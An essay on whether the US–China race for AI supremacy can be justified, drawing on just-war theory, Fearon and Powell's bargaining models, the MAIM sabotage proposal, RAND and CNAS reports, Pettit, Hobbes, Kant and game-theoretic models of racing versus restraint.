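In September 2002 George W. Bush's administration published a *National Security Strategy* that brought anticipatory war back into official doctrine. It argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction could strike without the visible preparations of an ordinary army, so the concept of an imminent threat had to adapt. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategy called this pre-emption, but when the time and place of an attack are unknown, pre-emption differs little from prevention. The invasion of Iraq followed six months later. The strategy also promised American forces strong enough to dissuade any rival from trying to equal them, which treats the loss of a lead as the danger, as Bessent does today.

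The philosopher David Luban replied in "Preventive War" (2004) by asking what would happen if every state had the same permission. He argues that governments judge distant threats badly, and that a right to attack a growing neighbour would turn many rivalries into wars. Two suspicious neighbours would each have a lawful reason to attack the other. Luban concludes that the rule is a bad one, even if it would sometimes produce a good war. He also rejects letting the United States claim the right for itself alone.

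Luban makes one exception, for potential victims of what he calls a rogue state. Such a state combines militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of using it and a build-up that makes it a genuine threat. It is so likely to attack that it matters less how far off the attack is. The exception is sensible, but it depends heavily on identifying rogue states correctly, and governments can easily apply the label to their enemies. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane would have accountable international institutions review the decision. An American hawk could argue that China qualifies, citing its threats against Taiwan and its military build-up, while a sceptic could reply that China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

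Luban worries about how often preventive wars would occur, while McMahan, in "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006), is more concerned with whom they kill. A soldier advancing across a border has made himself liable to attack. A conscript in barracks, whose rulers may start a war in five years, has so far done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. By then he may have left the army, or he may refuse to fight. Leaders already planning an unjust war could be liable, as perhaps could volunteers who have agreed to fight whatever war their rulers order. McMahan therefore does not rule out every preventive war. But most of the people it would kill are innocent at the time of the attack, so killing them needs a lesser-evil justification, which involves difficult weighing.

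McMahan's objection is a particular problem for an attack on a data centre, because the people inside are technicians, cleaners and guards. A few engineers elsewhere might know that they are building a weapon, but most people who work on a general-purpose model could sincerely say that they are building a tool for ordinary work such as accounting. Striking at night, or after a warning, would kill fewer people and so weaken the objection, though a warning would also give the owners time to move what matters.

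### Why rational states might fight

Moral criticism has not stopped states from fighting preventive wars, and political scientists have tried to explain why these wars might make sense to the people who start them. War destroys things both sides value, so if each side knows roughly who would win, both would do better to agree on a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) describes one situation in which they cannot, called a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but the promise isn't believable because nobody can make the state keep it. The declining state may then fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

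Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and the declining state values each year at d times the year before. Owning the whole thing forever is then worth 1/(1 − d). Let p be its chance of winning a war now, p′ its chance next year, after the rival has grown, and c the cost of war. If it waits, the most the rival can offer this year is everything, worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only enough to keep it from fighting. Attacking now pays if

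p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p′/(1 − d) − c).

Suppose a state values each year's benefit at 0.9 of the previous year's (d), has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now (p) but only a 0.2 chance later (p′), and would lose 1 by fighting (c). Attacking is then worth 6 to it, and waiting is worth 1.9. The rival would gladly make concessions to avoid the war, but it cannot offer more than the whole of this year's benefit, and its promises about later years are worthless.

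The formula assumes that the rival keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting later. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) gives a more demanding condition that holds however they divide those savings. War becomes unavoidable only if the rival's gain in bargaining power, discounted to the present, exceeds everything that peace would save. Attacking must be better than even the most generous peace the rival would still have reason to respect. The last column of the table applies Powell's condition, with c the same for both sides.

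| Case (d = 0.9) | Attack now | Wait, rival keeps the later savings | Wait, most generous peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, p′ = 0.2, c = 1 | 6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Smaller shift: p′ = 0.6 | 6 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| No shift: p′ = 0.7 | 6 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Nuclear-scale cost: c = 50 | −43 | 1 | 10 |

The original example passes Powell's test, because 6 exceeds 3.7. With the smaller shift, the declining state gains by attacking only if the rival would be stingy, so a generous settlement could prevent the war. A slower shift could also make the war avoidable. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.2 in ten equal yearly steps, it could get up to about 7.3 by waiting. Powell concludes that bargaining fails because of large, rapid shifts in power. An abrupt takeoff in AI would be such a shift, but the same progress spread over a decade might not be.

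With c at 50, attacking is never worthwhile. Even certain victory would be worth only 10, so the attacker would lose 40. This plausibly explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought over the balance of power once each could destroy the other.

But the formula gives the worst possible peace a value of zero, as though a dominated state only missed out on the prize. Supporters of racing think domination would be far worse than that. Let L be the harm of domination in the same units, and suppose that the declining state also suffers it if it loses the war. If domination is otherwise certain, a war that does 50 units of harm is the better choice once L exceeds about 73, which makes domination roughly one and a half times as bad as the nuclear war. If the chance of domination is only even, and the state otherwise keeps the whole prize, L has to exceed 320. If the chance is below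 about one in three, attacking is never the better choice, however bad domination is, because the war itself carries a 30 per cent risk of losing and being dominated. The argument for a preventive attack on a nuclear power therefore works only if domination is both worse than nuclear war and quite likely.

The model also explains why a state might behave this way, but it does not show that doing so would be right. It counts only the two governments' gains and losses, leaving out the harm to conscripts and to people in third countries exposed to the fallout.

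### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, try to use this logic without going to war. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any great power that saw a rival about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would try to stop it, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Since each side can expect this, neither has much reason to bid for dominance. The three believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable.

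Sabotage has some moral advantages over nuclear deterrence. Corrupting a training run kills nobody, and the threat is to machines, not to the population of a city as in Walzer's "commitment to murder". In the model, sabotage lets the declining state stop the shift in power at a far lower c than war. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, which gives its rivals a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. That defence depends on the disputed premise about disarming strikes, since a rival confident that its submarines would survive such a strike would have less reason to resort to sabotage.

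The proposal has many critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy assesses the dispute by estimating a probability for each step, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they would, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence by sabotage works as described.

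The same figures also imply a worse outcome, with about a 17 per cent chance that the United States keeps racing while under attack. This combines a 42 per cent chance (70 per cent of 60 per cent) that China attacks effectively with a 40 per cent chance that the United States then refuses to back down. Not every such case would end in a large war, but Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking and cutting cables to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the continent to destroy its electronics.

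One difficulty is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI research speeds up gradually, and a country could add computing power a little at a time without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. He gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets but is more careful than it would be if no country ever did. He also expects a state to begin with minor sabotage, which would show its rival what it would not tolerate. This is plausible if progress takes months or years, but an abrupt takeoff might leave no time for minor sabotage.

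A state might also put its data centres underground, or spread training over many sites, so that attacks would achieve little. For that reason, as Delaney notes, a supporter of mutual sabotage should want data centres far from cities and security loose enough for rivals to inspect and interfere. Few governments would accept that. Weak security also helps criminals and terrorists steal a model, and the American policy of guarding a lead favours hardening everything. But better protection against hackers makes a frightened rival more reliant on bombs.

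### What RAND and CNAS found

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios in which the race might lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent one. RAND also published the research as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

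This makes sense in Powell's terms. A state without AGI has to guess what its rival will be able to do, and would be attacking a country that may be at least as strong. A state that has just acquired AGI may be at the height of its relative power and can see a competitor catching up. Suppose the monopolist would win a war now with probability 0.95 and next year with probability 0.5, and c is 1. Attacking is then worth 8.5, while the most generous peace is worth 6.4. The finding weakens the idea that winning the race would end the danger, because the winner would have its own reason to start a preventive war. It would also have the weakest moral excuse, since it would be killing people to keep an advantage rather than to escape domination.

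The newsletter Import AI drew a different worry from the RAND study. The risk of an attack depends on leaders believing that AI will be extremely powerful, so people who explain the stakes to governments may be making war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant is hardly an acceptable remedy, and they could panic later. But the worry does suggest that officials should be careful with slogans such as "whoever wins AI wins", which could lead the losing side to believe it has nothing left to lose.

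The think tank report that attracted the most attention this year is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Its fairly restrained summary stipulates a world in which AGI exists or is close, without predicting one, and describes its method as "informed speculation". It finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, and that building it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Stokes's nine recommendations include talks with China, better ways to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants officials to run an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might act to block a Chinese AGI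 programme and the means it would use, though the summary does not mention bombing.

Press accounts were more dramatic. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), included the word "consider". Collins (2026) omitted it in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* and presented bombing as Stokes's advice. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but its summary does not make that assumption. He also quoted Stokes as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to other coverage, Stokes discussed preventive strikes as an option, warned that they could cause a general war, and said at an online event that the Pentagon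 and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence would justify them. The press therefore did not invent the subject, but planning for a strike and asking what evidence it would require are different from recommending one.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that it would be reckless to bomb data centres because of how China might later use them. Grotius made the same objection to wars fought on suspicion. Planning for such an attack is easier to defend than carrying it out, because officials who have considered the evidence and consequences in advance may be less likely to strike in a panic. But planning can also make an attack seem normal, and the rival has to judge whether it is only a precaution or preparation for a strike.

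Georgia Tech lists attacks on data centres in this year's war with Iran, including a missile, apparently American or Israeli, that struck an Iranian state bank's data centre in Tehran in March. In April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. These attacks came during a war, whereas a strike on China would start one. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the reports about Stokes by threatening missile strikes on the American mainland, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a story from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but an American planner could not count on Beijing reacting more calmly.

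### The rival's right to strike first

Wilkins quotes a passage about a "laggard state" sabotaging "the leading state" to stop it. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the laggard is currently China, so a right of preventive attack, like the claim to an emergency, would belong to China first. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, since Russia cannot compete by building its own.

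American rhetoric strengthens the Chinese case. A planner in Beijing could read that Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991" and note that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as a threat. This falls short of the manifest intent to injure that Walzer requires. But by Vattel's looser standard, if a growing power says it wants lasting superiority, its neighbours have grounds to demand guarantees and to fight if it refuses.

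If a moral principle permits preventive attack by governments with good intentions, it will in practice permit both the United States and China to attack, because each will judge its own intentions to be good. An American could argue that only democracies should have this permission because their intentions are better, but even if that is true, China's leaders do not believe it. Each side then has good reason to fear that the other is about to attack, and a strike that began as prevention starts to look like pre-emption.

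A state can weaken a rival's motive for preventive war without attacking anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever the transition to AGI brings, by making its AI systems more resilient and building defences against an adversary's new weapons. In the model, such measures raise p′, the chance of holding out after the rival has grown. In the original example, a declining state that expected its chance to fall only to 0.5 could accept a generous peace, and if it expected a chance above about 0.66, it would have no reason to attack even if the rival offered stingy terms. The same measures would help China resist an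 American lead, so an American government that feared a preventive strike would have some reason to want China to adopt them.

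## Whether fear of being dominated justifies dominating others

Even if a state with a decisive advantage in AI never attacked anyone, other countries would depend on its goodwill, and many people find that prospect intolerable in itself. They fear domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. The racing argument treats this fear as a reason to win, but a country that wins puts everyone else in the position it was afraid of.

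This idea of domination comes from republicanism, a tradition that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines republican liberty as independence from arbitrary power. To the Romans, a slave with a kind master was still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the modern example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker has what Pettit calls latitude but lacks liberty, because the employer could withdraw the permission.

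Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone who can interfere more or less at will dominates the choice. Having that power is enough for domination, whatever the person's motives, so a check on the power can end it but kindness cannot. Pettit thinks people can be free enough without perfect protection, as long as they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sometimes, he thinks, social pressure alone is enough to restrain the rich.

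### From persons to peoples

*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) extends the account to states. Pettit argues that a people is free only if its citizens control their government and no outsider does. Outsiders can interfere by invading, imposing sanctions, shutting a country out of international bodies or deceiving it. When a foreign power can do these things at will, a country's voters no longer fully control their government. Pettit objects to this for the voters' sake, since he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. His test is whether representatives of different countries can speak frankly to one another, with none forced to plead and none entitled to speak as a master.

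Unlike Walzer's exemption, an appeal to domination gives supporters of racing a complaint that applies before any attack. Suppose China had a decisive strategic advantage and a benevolent government. Congress could pass whatever laws it liked, but only for as long as Beijing didn't mind. An American could object to that without predicting an attack. The objection is much weaker against an ordinary lead. In the extreme case of domination, the stronger party can interfere without consequences or opposition, but a country that is seven months behind and has nuclear submarines at sea can still impose severe consequences for interference.

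On the same account, American supremacy would be wrong too, because France, Japan and Brazil, as well as China, would depend on Washington's goodwill. Pettit argues that a people is one among many, so it can claim only those liberties that every people could hold at the same time. These include making its own laws but not interfering in other countries, except perhaps in retaliation. He also excludes contributing one-sidedly to global harms such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Reckless development of superintelligence would seem to be excluded for the same reason.

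The symmetry objection is that anyone who justifies their own supremacy on the grounds that being dominated is wrong relies on a principle that also condemns that supremacy. Symmetry alone would not make seeking supremacy wrong. Two runners can both try to win without wronging each other, because the loser keeps all his rights. But the loser of a race for AI supremacy would lose its freedom from domination, which the principle protects.

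One response is to deny that unused power wrongs anybody. The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about subordination, or being made someone's inferior. As Pettit describes his view, greater power subordinates people only if it registers with them, for instance because the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or because the weaker party submits. A superpower that never used its supremacy or took advantage of it might then be blameless. But Kolodny's complaint concerns relations between individual human beings, and he thinks it is a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, so the complaint is hard to use against the Chinese state too. Anyone who thinks unused power is harmless also has no complaint about a Chinese lead until China does something with it, and so must rely on uncertain forecasts of what China would do.

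### Hobbes's licence

The best philosophical argument for seeking mastery out of fear is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagines people living without any common authority. None of them can count on the others' restraint, so the most reasonable way to be safe is to act first and master as many people as possible, until one sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". He regards this as no more than self-preservation requires. The argument applies even to peaceable people, because some men enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who would rather live "within modest bounds" will not survive for long if they only defend themselves. By this reasoning, the United States would have grounds to seek AI dominance even if China were not wicked, because it cannot be sure of China's restraint.

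Hobbes thought that states were in a less desperate position than individuals without a government. He compared kings to gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries, but he noted that their subjects can still farm, build and trade behind those frontiers. A supporter of racing can reply that AI might make frontiers useless. That may turn out to be true, but fear alone would then not be enough to justify racing, because the argument would also depend on a disputed forecast about weapons.

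The argument also assumes rough equality. Hobbes points out that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody's mastery is ever secure, so everyone eventually does better to accept a common authority. A decisive strategic advantage would end this equality. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, on God's natural kingdom, Hobbes follows the same reasoning to conclude that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone at his own discretion. A state that gained supremacy on these grounds could keep it indefinitely, because it would no longer have the weakness that pushes everyone else towards an agreement.

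Hobbes gives everyone the licence to dominate others out of fear, and he adds that nothing is unjust where there is no common power. China would then do no wrong by seeking dominance. The United States could resist, but it would have no grievance, and other countries would have no moral reason to take its side. This position is consistent, but few American politicians would want to defend it, because they believe their country is in the right.

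### Kant's alternative

Immanuel Kant agreed with much of Hobbes's diagnosis. His *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) holds that states without a common law endanger one another merely by being neighbours, and that peace is something they have to establish. But he draws a different conclusion, that a frightened state may demand that its neighbours join it in a federation, which would protect each member's freedom without acquiring power over any of them.

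Kant noticed that every ruler would like to secure lasting peace by governing the whole world, but he thought even a world of hostile, separate states was better. He argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* emphasises that he also did not want peace to rest on a balance of power with no law behind it.

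Kant also proposed a test under which an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. He applies it to whether weaker states may jointly attack a neighbour simply because it has grown powerful. If they announced this principle in advance, the neighbour would strike first. A policy of seeking supremacy before a rival can get it has a similar flaw, because announcing it gives the rival a reason to hurry. The policy doesn't pass just because American officials often announce it, since what matters is whether the announcement provokes the resistance that the policy was meant to prevent. Kant admits that a state with decisive power can announce any principle it likes, because nobody can resist it. The test can therefore count against a state that is still racing but can't show that a state that has already won acted justly.

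Kant was not fully consistent about this. Two years later, in *The Science of Right*, he wrote that a powerful neighbour can injure a weaker country merely by being powerful, and that without a common legal order the weaker country could rightfully attack. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* finds a similar thought in the earlier essay, that amassing soldiers, money or allies provokes the neighbours and can give them a right to attack first. Such a right is hard to reconcile with the test of publicity. The idea that power alone can injure is close to the republican view that power can be objectionable before anyone uses it. But Kant derives from it a right to a balance of power, which belongs to the weaker side. That right could support American resistance to Chinese supremacy, or Chinese resistance to American supremacy, but not a state's pursuit of supremacy for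 itself.

One objection is that no existing federation could restrain both the United States and China, so a government cannot rely on one for protection. Kant could reply that states have a duty to build one. He also wanted standing armies to disappear only gradually, and he approved of citizens training to defend their country. Until a federation exists, a frightened state may defend itself, but this doesn't settle how much strength defence requires.

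### What a rival can see

In 1950 the German-born political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's defensive measures make others less safe, so they arm in turn. All of them end up in more danger, though each does only what caution seems to require. The British historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the same problem at about the same time, explained that good intentions help little because a government that knows it means no harm and wants only to be safe forgets that its rival cannot know this. It therefore takes the rival's precautions as proof of malice.

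In Glasgow in February 1912, for example, Winston Churchill, who was then in charge of the Royal Navy, called the British fleet a necessity and the German fleet more of a luxury. Britain did need command of the sea to import its food. But a fleet strong enough to guarantee those imports could also cut off German trade, and the speech caused outrage in Germany.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can build a fortress without causing much alarm, because a fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike. With AI, the preparations certainly do look alike. A model that finds flaws in its owner's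 networks so that engineers can fix them could also find flaws in a rival's networks, and nobody can tell from the size of a data centre which purpose it will serve. Whether AI favours attack is much less clear, as the dispute over disarming strikes shows.

A strategist in Beijing can therefore make the same argument for racing by swapping the names of the two countries, and American export controls would strengthen the case. Washington says the controls protect a lead that it will use responsibly, but they are meant to keep China behind, and Beijing can object to that without misreading American motives.

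Better communication could remove some unnecessary fear, but not the republican complaint. Suppose Chinese officials could read the minds of everyone in the American government and found only defensive motives. They would still know that a later president might think differently, and that China could do nothing about it.

### Would a democratic winner be different?

An American will answer that the two winners would not be alike. Amodei's preference for a democratic lead rests on this difference, and there is a good case for it. Courts, reporters and opposition parties can expose what elected governments do abroad. Kant thought that republics would be slow to start wars because the citizens who have to consent also have to fight, pay and live with the debts, whereas a monarch gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties. Domination also comes in degrees, so a power with some checks on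 it dominates less than a power with none. If one state is bound to become supreme, a Kenyan has reason to hope for one whose newspapers can attack its government.

How much less the Kenyan would be dominated depends on who controls the checks. Pettit considers a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well from one another. They remain dominated, because nothing they can do obliges it to continue. Elections in the colonizing country do not change this. Britain gave the vote to many more of its own men in 1867 and 1884, while people in India had no vote for the Parliament that ruled them. American voters could restrain an American superpower, but mainly for their own reasons, such as casualties and cost. Kant's argument that republics would be peaceful assumes that war hurts the citizens who vote for it, but those citizens would have less reason to oppose war if machines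 did the fighting and AI produced the wealth to pay for it.

A supporter of racing might find a better argument in Pettit's own theory. He thinks that every people has a claim against foreign domination, but that only states representing their people can make this claim for themselves. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) reports that Pettit calls it "madness" to hold up the independence of oppressive states as an ideal. American supremacy over the Chinese government might then not wrong the Chinese people, and might even help them.

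Gädeke replies that people under a dictatorship still have one collective power, to overthrow it and build a state of their own. In her example, young guerrillas depose the dictator of a small country that a far stronger neighbour already dominates. They can carry out only the plans that the neighbour tolerates. The neighbour therefore dominated the people as well as the dictator before the revolution, and it still dominates the people afterwards. She also asks who would judge whether foreign domination does more good than harm. If the dominant state judges this for itself, it is already exercising unchecked power, and having a good reason for that power does not check it. Her argument allows particular interventions under institutions that both sides share, but not permanent supremacy. Even if Pettit is right about oppressive governments, his exception covers China at most, and American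 supremacy would extend to dozens of democracies.

The winner also might not stay democratic. Anthropic's fear that AI could free rulers from needing human enforcers applies to elected rulers too. An American president with machines to police the country would no longer depend on officers who might refuse an unlawful order. Losing the rival could also do harm, because a supreme power would not have to care how it looked to anyone. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to consider school segregation in the light of the struggle with the Soviet Union, because racial discrimination was supplying material for Communist propaganda. Rivalry does not reliably protect liberty, though, since the same struggle also produced loyalty purges and blacklists.

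The difference between democracy and autocracy is therefore a reason to prefer one supreme power to another if the world has to have one, but it would not make the winner's position rightful. A government's oppression at home also does not prove that it would attack or govern people abroad.

### Enough strength to resist

Fear might justify a more modest aim than supremacy. Hobbes says that the number of people who must join together to be safe depends on their enemy. Their group is large enough when the enemy's advantage would not decide a war, and so would not tempt the enemy to start one. A state that applied this advice to AI would aim only to be able to hold out against its rival.

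Two states can both be safe from domination only if resistance takes less strength than conquest. Suppose their capabilities are A and B, and each feels safe when it has at least *m* times the other's capability. If A ≥ *m*B and B ≥ *m*A, then A ≥ *m*²A, so *m* cannot be more than 1. Both states can be safe with room to spare if each needs only half its rival's capability to hold out, but if each insists on a 20 per cent lead, at least one will always feel unsafe.

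Uncertainty about a rival's strength can lead two states that want only to resist domination to try to overtake each other. Suppose each state needs 80 per cent of its rival's capability to resist, but fears the rival may be 30 per cent stronger than it looks. Each will then want 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04 times the capability it can see. If both are in fact only as strong as they look, each is aiming for 4 per cent more capability than the other has.

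Parity becomes harder still to maintain if advantages compound. In the model Davidson used for economies, the growth rate rises in proportion to size. If AI capability grew the same way, a state that began with 95 per cent of the leader's capability would have about 90 per cent when the leader's had doubled, 66 per cent when it had grown tenfold, and only 16 per cent when it had grown a hundredfold. A state content to be slightly behind would therefore fall far behind. Parity would last only if the two states were exactly equal, the follower could copy the leader, or they agreed to limit how fast they grew.

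A state's ability to resist domination may depend little on its share of AI capability. If hidden submarines and decoys continue to work, a country could be far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to coerce. Supporters of supremacy therefore have to show both that an AI advantage compounds quickly and that it overcomes such defences. If either claim is false, parity or less is enough to resist. If both are true, there may be no option between dominating and being dominated, in which case China would not have one either.

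A government that says it wants only protection could make that claim believable by stating how much capability would be enough and accepting that its rival may have the same. The goal of "staying ahead" sets no such limit.

### Countries that cannot win

Most countries cannot race for AI supremacy, and many of them already have some experience of being dominated. Gädeke mentions states that urgently need loans and must accept economic and political reforms dictated by lenders such as the International Monetary Fund. Their citizens can protest against the lenders but cannot control them. Americans who dread depending on Beijing's goodwill fear a more extreme version of that position.

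Weak states have traditionally protected themselves by joining together, as Hobbes's weak men do, or by playing strong states off against each other. After the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt obtained the money from the Soviet Union. It could not have done so in a world with one supreme power. But competition between great powers can be terrible for the countries caught up in it, as the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Angola showed. A government in Cairo or Brasília might reasonably want neither side to win and both to compete much less dangerously.

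Kritski and Almeida (2026) write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would help the other. They deny that AI is a race with a finish line and think that describing it as one makes the dangers worse. Yet they do not want to get rid of fear. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas's idea, from *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), that people who live with very powerful technology should be guided by the worst it could do. They see this fear as a reason to limit military AI, and argue that civil society must help set the limits alongside governments, armed forces and technology companies.

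Jonas and Hobbes draw opposite conclusions from fear partly because they have different dangers in mind. In Hobbes's account, people fear one another, so each can hope to become safe by mastering the others. Jonas feared what technology itself might do to human life, and a country does not escape that danger by being the first to build it.

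## Whether racing is necessary: cooperation, restraint and the risks a race adds

Emergency and lesser-evil arguments both fail if a less harmful course would work. Walzer allowed Britain to bomb cities only on the assumption that it had no other way to avoid defeat, and an act justified as the lesser evil has to be better than every milder option, not just better than doing nothing. Supporters of racing therefore have to claim that a state can prevent a rival's dominance only by achieving dominance first. They usually defend this claim by saying that everyone would be better off if nobody raced, but that neither state can safely hold back because the other would race anyway. Whether that is true depends largely on what a state would gain by racing while the other held back.

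### Two games

In this example, two states each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one of them.

| Outcome for the state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. In both games, holding back is worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so holding back is better whenever q is above 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q. That is always 1 more than holding back, so each state does better by racing however much it trusts the other. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

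Game theorists also call the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none runs off after a hare. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the value of racing alone. A president will rate racing alone above mutual restraint if they expect sole possession of superintelligence to bring safety and wealth, but below mutual restraint if they expect it to bring war or a machine that nobody controls.

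The haste of companies and governments does not show what they stand to gain or lose by racing. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet compares them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. It also compares AI development to a race between cities to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. If AI is like that, a rival's progress is a poor reason to try to outdo it.

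### Would winning defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing put states in a trust dilemma. Those assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that the first superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military, including those of nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

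In such a world, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. A rival that had not noticed the importance of superintelligence would leave the project alone, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. Secrecy is unlikely to work, since the project would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but it would then have to be so close that neither side had time for safety. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the model would prevent the rival from keeping up cheaply, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

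A project that survived all this would produce a system able to overpower every army, including its own country's. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would be unusually hard to control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, and growth that fast would leave engineers little time to check whether their safety methods still worked. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over Congress and the courts as well as over China.

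This is a serious problem for anyone who holds the racing argument in its extreme form. If superintelligence would be less powerful than that form assumes, the race is less dangerous, but so is losing it. Still, Katzke and Futerman's argument does not quite show that racing is self-defeating, because both sides in a prisoner's dilemma also regret the outcome and still race. They have to show that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and a state with no competitor close behind could take more care. It would still risk foreign attack and a coup at home.

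They also describe how a government could reason its way into building superintelligence. The government puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if it doesn't at 20 per cent. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. But assuming China would keep control of its system, the government should refuse to build if it thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance. The weighing of lesser evils depended on the same comparison.

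In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be the proponents' view, and change one payoff at a time until they reach the trust dilemma. They say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proponents' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
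| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is harder to get | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

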